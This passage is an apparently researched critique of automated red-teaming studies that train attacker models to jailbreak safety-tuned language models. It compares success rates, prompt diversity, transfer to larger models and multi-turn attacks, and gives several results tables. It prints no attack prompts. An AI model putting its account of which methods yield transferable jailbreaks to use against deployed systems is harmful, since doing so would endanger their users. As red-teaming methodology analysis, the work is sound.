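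The cosine distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings, so it is 0 for identical prompts and near 1 for unrelated ones. Lee and colleagues report the mean distance over all pairs of generated prompts, including failed attacks, which are easy to vary. Suppose an attacker repeats one successful prompt 10% of the time and otherwise writes harmless prompts that lie 0.8 apart from one another and from the attack. Its mean distance is 0.79 even though it has found only one attack.

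The average distance between prompts also barely changes once an attacker has several kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker divides its prompts equally among k kinds, and the distance between two prompts is 0 if they are the same kind and 0.8 if they are not. The average is then 0.8 · (1 − 1/k), which is 0.40 for two kinds, 0.72 for ten and 0.79 for a hundred.

Lee and colleagues point out that a random attacker would have the highest variety but a low success rate, so they plot variety against success. They also sort each attacker's 10,000 prompts by harm score and compute the distance separately for each range of scores, so that failed prompts don't affect the figures for successful ones.

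Kwon and colleagues discard the failed prompts and group the successful ones by greedy clustering, with a similarity threshold of 0.7. Greedy clustering usually takes prompts one at a time, adding each to an existing cluster if it is similar enough and starting a new cluster if it isn't. The researchers also tried two other clustering methods on one set of 1,024 prompts from each attacker. HDBSCAN identifies dense groups and can treat isolated prompts as noise. Louvain links similar prompts into a network and divides it into communities.

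| Attacker | Successful prompts | Greedy clusters | HDBSCAN clusters | Louvain clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 29 | 23 | 3 | 21 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 5 | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |

Stable-GFlowNet finds between 4.5 and 7 times as many clusters as the plain GFlowNet, depending on the clustering method. Its lead over Jailbreak-R1 is much less certain, ranging from 10 times as many clusters with HDBSCAN to 1.1 times with Louvain. Kwon and colleagues take the HDBSCAN result as a sign that only GFlowNets match the whole distribution and so find its peaks. But HDBSCAN finds no dense groups when an attacker rarely repeats itself, so a low count would be an odd reason to rate Jailbreak-R1 lower.

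They also report that the cluster counts for both GFlowNets keep growing as the similarity threshold rises, while most other attackers level off early. They read this as evidence that Stable-GFlowNet covers many distinct subjects, but it may only reflect the number of successful prompts. At the strictest threshold, where only identical prompts share a cluster, the count is the number of different successful prompts. Jailbreak-R1's count can't exceed its 79 successful prompts, whereas Stable-GFlowNet has 976. Stable-GFlowNet and Jailbreak-R1 each cover seven hazard categories, compared with four for the plain GFlowNet.

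Counting clusters among a fixed number of prompts also favours attackers with high success rates. A developer who drew about 12,700 prompts from Jailbreak-R1 could expect as many successes as Stable-GFlowNet gets from 1,024, and probably many more kinds of successful prompt. Kwon and colleagues call Jailbreak-R1's success rate too low to be practical, but whether it is depends on how much compute each prompt takes. Jailbreak-R1 uses a fairly large amount, because it has 8 billion parameters and reasons in text before writing each prompt.

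### REINFORCE, PPO and GFlowNets against Gemma-2b-it

Lee and colleagues' most detailed comparison attacks Gemma-2b-it, a safety-tuned Google model with 2 billion parameters. All the trained attackers start from the same fine-tuned GPT-2. Another baseline uses no training and instead shows GPT-2 five known harmful prompts as examples and has it write another.

Lee and colleagues tested 1,024 prompts from each attacker on Gemma-2b-it, the original target, and on ten models the attackers had not been trained against. The table gives success rates, averaged over five runs, for Gemma-2b-it and four of the other models.

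| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Gemma-7b-it | Llama-2-70b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 18.31% | 24.89% | 7.71% | 20.34% | 25.48% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.94% | 1.22% | 0.16% | 2.08% | 6.26% |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 90.81% |
| PPO with novelty bonuses | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.57% | 14.74% | 4.59% | 13.21% | 43.64% |
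| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.16% | 67.84% | 22.94% | 52.01% | 66.63% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on Gemma-2b-it, the model it trained against, but its prompts were almost identical and failed completely on nine of the ten other models. The two-stage GFlowNet attacker's success rate on Gemma-2b-it was 13 percentage points lower, but its prompts worked on all ten other models, with success rates from 23% to 77%. Lee and colleagues also took prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat and tried them on GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model. About 65% succeeded, slightly more than the 62.7% on the original target.

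Lee and colleagues present this as a benefit of varied prompts, but variety doesn't by itself raise the average transfer rate, which is the average of each prompt's chance of working on the new model. Suppose every kind of attack has a 30% chance of working on another model. An attacker with one kind will score either 0% or 100%, and an attacker with fifty kinds will usually score near 30%, but the expected score is 30% for both. Variety makes the result more predictable and gives the developer a good chance that at least one attack will transfer.

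The REINFORCE results look like such a gamble. If each run ended with a single prompt, the whole row rests on about five prompts, nearly all of which worked on Mistral and none of which worked on the other nine models. Even with so few prompts, failure on all nine seems unlikely to be chance alone. Maximizing reward on one target may also select for prompts that exploit that target's peculiarities, which would be a disadvantage separate from the lack of variety.

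The untrained baseline, which uses in-context examples, beat the first GFlowNet stage on Gemma-2b-it and every other model except Mistral. Some of the baseline's prompts may be close copies of the examples, so they may add little to what a developer already has.

The hardest result to interpret is PPO's complete failure on Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, where none of its prompts scored above 0.2. PPO found effective but less varied prompts for GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, and achieved a moderate balance of effectiveness and variety on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The raw harm score probably didn't cause the failure, because REINFORCE learned from the same score and reached 98%, so the entropy and novelty bonuses are the more likely cause. The comparison doesn't include a PPO attacker without these bonuses, which would have tested this explanation.

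### The same kinds of attacker against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct

Kwon and colleagues do include PPO without a novelty bonus. Their attacker is Qwen2.5-1.5B, and their target is the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They fine-tune the attacker on the two public collections of harmful prompts that Lee and colleagues used. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs of 1,024 prompts each.

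| Attacker | Attack success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 2.54% ± 0.43 | 21.00 ± 2.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.23% ± 0.06 | 2.00 ± 1.00 |
| DPO with a replay buffer | 0.52% ± 0.06 | 5.33 ± 0.58 |
| PPO | 91.70% ± 2.95 | 3.00 ± 1.00 |
| PPO with curiosity | 36.75% ± 5.56 | 4.00 ± 3.00 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 93.75% ± 4.40 | 17.67 ± 6.51 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% ± 1.07 | 75.33 ± 10.97 |
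| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% ± 2.87 | 134.00 ± 12.77 |

PPO, the plain GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet all succeed more than 90% of the time and differ mainly in how many unique attacks they find. PPO's roughly 940 successful prompts fall into three clusters. Adding the curiosity bonus lowered PPO's success rate by 55 percentage points and produced one more cluster, a gain well within the variation between runs.

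The plain GFlowNet found about six times as many unique attacks as PPO. This is the closest thing in these papers to direct evidence that GFlowNet training covers more than PPO. But the untrained in-context baseline found slightly more unique attacks than the plain GFlowNet (21 compared with 17.67), from only about 26 successful prompts. A developer who wanted a list of weaknesses and didn't mind discarding failed prompts would have learned about as much without training anything.

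Stable-GFlowNet is clearly ahead of both, and its lead over the plain GFlowNet is many times the variation between runs. However, much of that lead comes from replacing the reference-model term with a fluency cutoff, and PPO might also benefit from a better reward. Kwon and colleagues describe their PPO baseline as maximizing reward and entropy, but they don't say whether it used the fluency cutoff or list the baseline's coefficients.

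The plain GFlowNet's prompts were very repetitive. Their SelfBLEU, which rises as prompts share more short runs of words, was 0.98 out of a possible 1. Only 2% of their three-word runs were distinct, and the 1,024 prompts used a vocabulary of about 78 words. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts were much less repetitive, with a SelfBLEU of 0.64, 38% distinct three-word runs and a vocabulary of about 1,500 words. Jailbreak-R1's prompts were far less repetitive still, with a SelfBLEU of 0.07.

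### Reconciling the two experiments

The results seem to conflict. PPO fails outright in one experiment but finds successful, repetitive attacks in the other. The plain GFlowNet produces varied but weak attacks on Gemma-2b-it, and effective but repetitive ones on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | Gemma-2b-it experiment | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct experiment |
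|---|---|---|
| Attacker size | 124 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Success after supervised fine-tuning | 3.94% | 0.23% |
| New prompts in GFlowNet training | about 320,000 | about 25,600 |
| Harm classifier | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
| Novelty bonus compares a prompt with | all earlier prompts | prompts in the replay buffer |

(The 25,600 assumes 64 new prompts per update and the 400 updates for which Kwon and colleagues list training times.)

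Most of the disagreement about PPO disappears when attackers with and without a novelty bonus are compared separately. Without the bonus, maximizing reward gives a high success rate and almost no variety in both experiments, with either REINFORCE (98.45%) or PPO (91.70%). With the bonus, success falls to 0% and 36.75%, respectively. The size of the fall probably depends on the weights of the bonuses and on how many earlier prompts they cover, since it is harder to differ from every earlier prompt than from only those in a buffer.

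The plain GFlowNet results are harder to reconcile. The Qwen target wasn't obviously easier, since the fine-tuned attacker started with a lower success rate there. This comparison is rough because the two starting rates come from different attackers and tests. A larger attacker may explain the results better. When Bartoldson and colleagues reran the first stage with a 1-billion-parameter Llama attacker, it also reached a very high success rate with a low cosine distance of 0.32, and the corresponding diversity score for the GFlowNet baseline on Qwen was 0.33. Perhaps a larger model learns to exploit one reliable weakness, while GPT-2 never learns a difficult target well enough to collapse onto one.

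The opposite descriptions also result partly from the use of different measures. Lee and colleagues called the plain GFlowNet's prompts diverse based on cosine distance, although about 88% of its prompts against Gemma-2b-it failed. An attacker that has changed little from its fine-tuned starting point will keep most of the variety it had there. The GFlowNet on Qwen had changed much more, and the count of unique attacks excluded its failed prompts.

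The runs on Qwen also differed greatly in diversity, with a score of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.23. A description such as "effective but repetitive" may therefore fit some runs better than others.

Tuning effort was also uneven. Kwon and colleagues tried a range of values for the fluency threshold, the number of unlikely tokens it considers and the size of reward differences to ignore, but they report no such search for PPO. Lee and colleagues evidently tried to balance their PPO reward, but they don't list the weights. Neither experiment compares the GFlowNet with a PPO attacker that has the same optimum, which would be the fairest comparison because any remaining difference would come from training.

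### Safety-tuned copies as a test of coverage

Kwon and colleagues also ran a cross-attack test like the one Yun and colleagues used for *Active Attacks*. They tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each to refuse a different attacker's prompts. The table gives the success rates against these copies.

| Attacker | Copy tuned on Jailbreak-R1 | Copy tuned on Rainbow Teaming | Copy tuned on plain GFlowNet | Copy tuned on Stable-GFlowNet |
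|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| PPO with curiosity | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Plain GFlowNet | 19.86% | 64.13% | 4.69% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 56.25% | 83.24% | 22.53% | 0.75% |

PPO's 91.70% success rate falls to almost zero on every tuned copy. This is consistent with PPO producing only three kinds of prompt, all of which a modest amount of tuning can block. But the tuning sets also included the public collections that the attackers had started from, and those prompts alone might be enough to stop PPO. A copy tuned only on the public prompts would have been a useful control.

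The copies tuned on prompts from Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming allow the fairest comparison of the two GFlowNets, because neither GFlowNet supplied those prompts. Stable-GFlowNet has the higher success rate on both copies, and its successful prompts form 88 and 110 clusters, compared with 8 and 14 for the plain GFlowNet. Its lead in success rate on the Rainbow Teaming copy is less certain, because the plain GFlowNet's 64.13% has a standard deviation of 29 points.

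The same copies are less useful for judging Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming as sources of training prompts. Kwon and colleagues repeated the prompts from low-success attackers until each set had around 900. With about 75 successes per run, each Jailbreak-R1 prompt would appear about 12 times. Drawing more prompts instead would have produced a more varied training set, and probably a better defence.

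Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with six tuned copies of Gemma-2b-it. The copy tuned on prompts from their two-stage attacker resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, and none of the other copies could withstand the two-stage attacker.

### Transfer to newer models and some inconsistent figures

Kwon and colleagues also tried the prompts written for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on four other models, without further training. They report no PPO results for this test. The table shows the number of unique attacks.

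| Attacker | Gemma3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 24.3 | 29.7 | 4.0 | 78.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 31.0 | 31.3 | 15.3 | 69.3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 30.7 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 3.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 34.7 | 52.0 | 37.3 | 90.0 |

Kwon and colleagues call Stable-GFlowNet's performance overwhelming, which is fair only in comparison with the plain GFlowNet. On three of the four models, its lead over the runner-up is smaller than its own standard deviation. On gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the runner-up is again the untrained baseline.

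The success rates support the idea that a repetitive attacker gets unpredictable results when it moves to a new target. On Llama-3.2-3B, the plain GFlowNet averaged 32%, twice the rate of Stable-GFlowNet, but with a standard deviation of 32 points. Because it uses so few kinds of attack, its success rate can vary from very high in one run to almost zero in another.

Two columns of the published transfer table appear to give fractions labeled as percentages. Stable-GFlowNet's success rate on gpt-oss-20B is listed as 0.51%, which would be about five of 1,024 prompts. Five prompts can't form 90 clusters, so the rate is almost certainly 51%. By the same reasoning, the 0.18% listed for Qwen3-4B should be 18%.

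Rainbow Teaming's 66.11% success rate on the original target looks wrong. It conflicts with the method's 38 successes in the clustering comparison and with its result on the copy of the target tuned with its own prompts. On that copy, its success rate of 1.76% corresponds to 18 prompts, and it has 18 unique attacks, so every successful prompt counted as unique. A true rate of 3% or 4% on the original target would fit that pattern and the 33 unique attacks reported there.

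Jailbreak-R1 has another suspicious entry. Its number of unique attacks is 5.67 (standard deviation 4.51) on both the copy tuned with Rainbow Teaming and the copy tuned with Stable-GFlowNet, even though its success rates on them are 4.82% and 0.55%. Its successful attacks are nearly all different elsewhere, so it should have closer to 49 unique attacks on the Rainbow Teaming copy. One count was probably copied into the wrong place. These errors don't affect the comparison between PPO and the two GFlowNets, but they are a reason to treat small differences in the tables with caution.

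### GFlowRL in multi-turn attacks

In the red-teaming experiment by Liu and colleagues, the attacker receives a harmful request from a standard collection and has to get the target to fulfil it in a multi-turn conversation. The attacker doesn't have to discover what to ask for. This task is closer to jailbreaking than to the single-prompt red-teaming in the other experiments.

The requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections. Liu and colleagues compare GFlowRL with X-Teaming, in which several models cooperate on an attack, and SEMA, a trained multi-turn attacker that shares two authors with GFlowRL. The table gives the share of requests for which a single attempt succeeded.

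| Target | Collection | X-Teaming | SEMA | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AdvBench | 39.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 24.2% | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AdvBench | 44.2% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Average | AdvBench | 36.0% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 45.3% | 74.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 22.0% | 70.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 44.7% | 79.8% | 85.5% |
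| Average | HarmBench | 37.3% | 75.0% | 79.5% |

GFlowRL leads SEMA in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points. Several of these gaps are small enough for chance to matter. With 400 requests, for example, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of requests alone. But a modest real advantage is plausible because GFlowRL leads in all six. GFlowRL's red-teaming code builds on SEMA's and uses its default training settings unless stated otherwise, which removes some of the differences that complicate the other comparisons.

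Liu and colleagues consider FlowRL's failure to converge on this task the strongest evidence for their simpler estimate of Z. The failure also shows that sampling in proportion to reward doesn't make training stable by itself. They describe GFlowRL as handling the tasks where either GFlowNet-style or PPO-style training works, which implies that ordinary reward maximization could handle this task.

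These success rates measure coverage of a fixed list of harms, so an attacker could score well by using the same conversational trick for every request. The main comparison doesn't measure how varied the attacks are. Liu and colleagues report diversity scores elsewhere, but for solutions to mathematics problems. A language model rated GFlowRL at 3.93 on a scale of 1 to 5, FlowRL at 2.64, GRPO at 1.21 and PPO at 1.15. These scores are little evidence of whether GFlowRL would find more kinds of attack.

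### English and Turkish attackers

In their basic set-up, Ozcam and colleagues use Qwen3-1.7B as the attacker, Gemma3-4B as the target and Qwen3Guard-8B as the harm classifier. GFlowNet training and the second stage raised the success rate from 8% to 79% and the average harm score from 0.14 to 0.71, and lowered the average cosine similarity between prompts from 0.62 to 0.54. The attacker therefore became both more effective and more varied, which is unusual, since most of the methods above improve one while worsening the other. The change in similarity is fairly small, though, and there are no repeated runs to show how much it would vary.

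Cleaning and extending the starting prompts improved results in both languages. Turkish attackers succeeded more often than English ones but produced more similar prompts. The difference in similarity may partly come from how it was measured, because an embedding model trained on less Turkish than English could place unrelated Turkish sentences closer together than their English equivalents.

Ozcam and colleagues then tried the prompts on Gemma3-12B, a larger version of the same target. The English prompts still had a high success rate, but the Turkish prompts succeeded much less often than before. The researchers attribute the drop to the lower variety of the Turkish prompts. This explanation has the same weakness as the earlier argument about transfer, since low variety makes the success rate less predictable but doesn't lower it on average. The larger model may be better at recognizing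 harmful requests in Turkish. Training several Turkish attackers, or translating the successful English prompts into Turkish, could help distinguish these explanations.

Ozcam and colleagues concede that their prompts are still too similar to one another, but argue that the high harm scores make up for it. This is hard to accept for red-teaming, because the REINFORCE attacker on Gemma-2b-it had a nearly perfect success rate and was almost useless for finding weaknesses. They also describe their English attacks as more successful than those of Lee and colleagues, but their experiments vary the dataset, classifier, language and target within their own system. They don't test a PPO attacker or any other red-teaming method, so the paper can't show that a GFlowNet was the right choice.

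### Variation between runs

Stability can mean that training converges, that an attacker stays varied, or that repeated runs give similar results. In the experiments of Kwon and colleagues, PPO's attacks consistently collapsed into a narrow range, but its results were fairly similar across runs. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 2.95 points, about the same as Stable-GFlowNet's 2.87 and smaller than the plain GFlowNet's 4.40.

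Across three runs, the standard deviation of the number of unique attacks was 37% of the mean for the plain GFlowNet and 10% for Stable-GFlowNet. It was 75% for PPO with curiosity, but that method averaged only four unique attacks, so a difference of one or two changes the percentage a lot. All three percentages are imprecise because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The larger spread for the plain GFlowNet than for Stable-GFlowNet fits the rest of the evidence, since it would occur if the plain GFlowNet kept more kinds of attack in some runs than in others.

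The learning curves also favor Stable-GFlowNet. Its new prompts reached an average log harm score of −1 (a geometric mean score of about 0.37) at roughly update 250, about a hundred updates before the plain GFlowNet's. However, the two were trained on different rewards, and the plain version was also constrained by the reference model.

Lee and colleagues average their main results over five runs, but these runs cover only their own settings for PPO. If a setting weights the reward badly, PPO can score zero in all five runs, so the repeats don't show how it would perform with better weights. Liu and colleagues report single success rates with no measure of spread in their main red-teaming comparison.

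### Training costs

Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the two GFlowNet stages together took less than half as long as PPO. Peak memory was similar for the GFlowNet, PPO and REINFORCE, between 78 and 80 gigabytes. The replay buffer seems to explain the difference in time better than PPO's novelty bonuses, which compare every prompt with all the earlier ones, because REINFORCE had no such bonuses and took even longer than PPO.

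These times are for complete runs and don't measure how long each method took to reach a given coverage. PPO never found a usable prompt on Llama-2-7b-chat, so it never reached any coverage there, but on an easier target it might have reached the given level before the run ended.

Stable-GFlowNet takes about as much time and memory to train as a plain GFlowNet. Kwon and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds per training step, compared with 4.7 for the plain version, and peak memory of 22 gigabytes for both. Generating the attack prompts takes nearly half of the time. Complete runs took 2 to 2.5 hours on four consumer graphics cards, or 8 to 10 GPU-hours. The paper has no equivalent figures for PPO, and the earlier PPO times involved a larger target and different hardware, so only one experiment supports the compute advantage over PPO.

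### The age and size of the targets

The targets in these comparisons are small and mostly old. Lee and colleagues trained attackers against models from 2019 to 2024, none with more than 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct dates from 2024, and Gemma3-4B from 2025. Larger models appear only in transfer tests, where the attacker never learns from their responses. Llama-3-70b-instruct, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20B were all vulnerable to some of the prompts, so larger models share some of the weaknesses found in small ones.

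None of the single-prompt experiments trains an attacker directly against a large proprietary model. Such a model may refuse nearly everything a small attacker writes at first, and its developer may run filters that block prompts before they reach the model. Either would leave the attacker with fewer useful scores to learn from, and a shortage of useful scores was probably already a problem on Gemma-2b-it.
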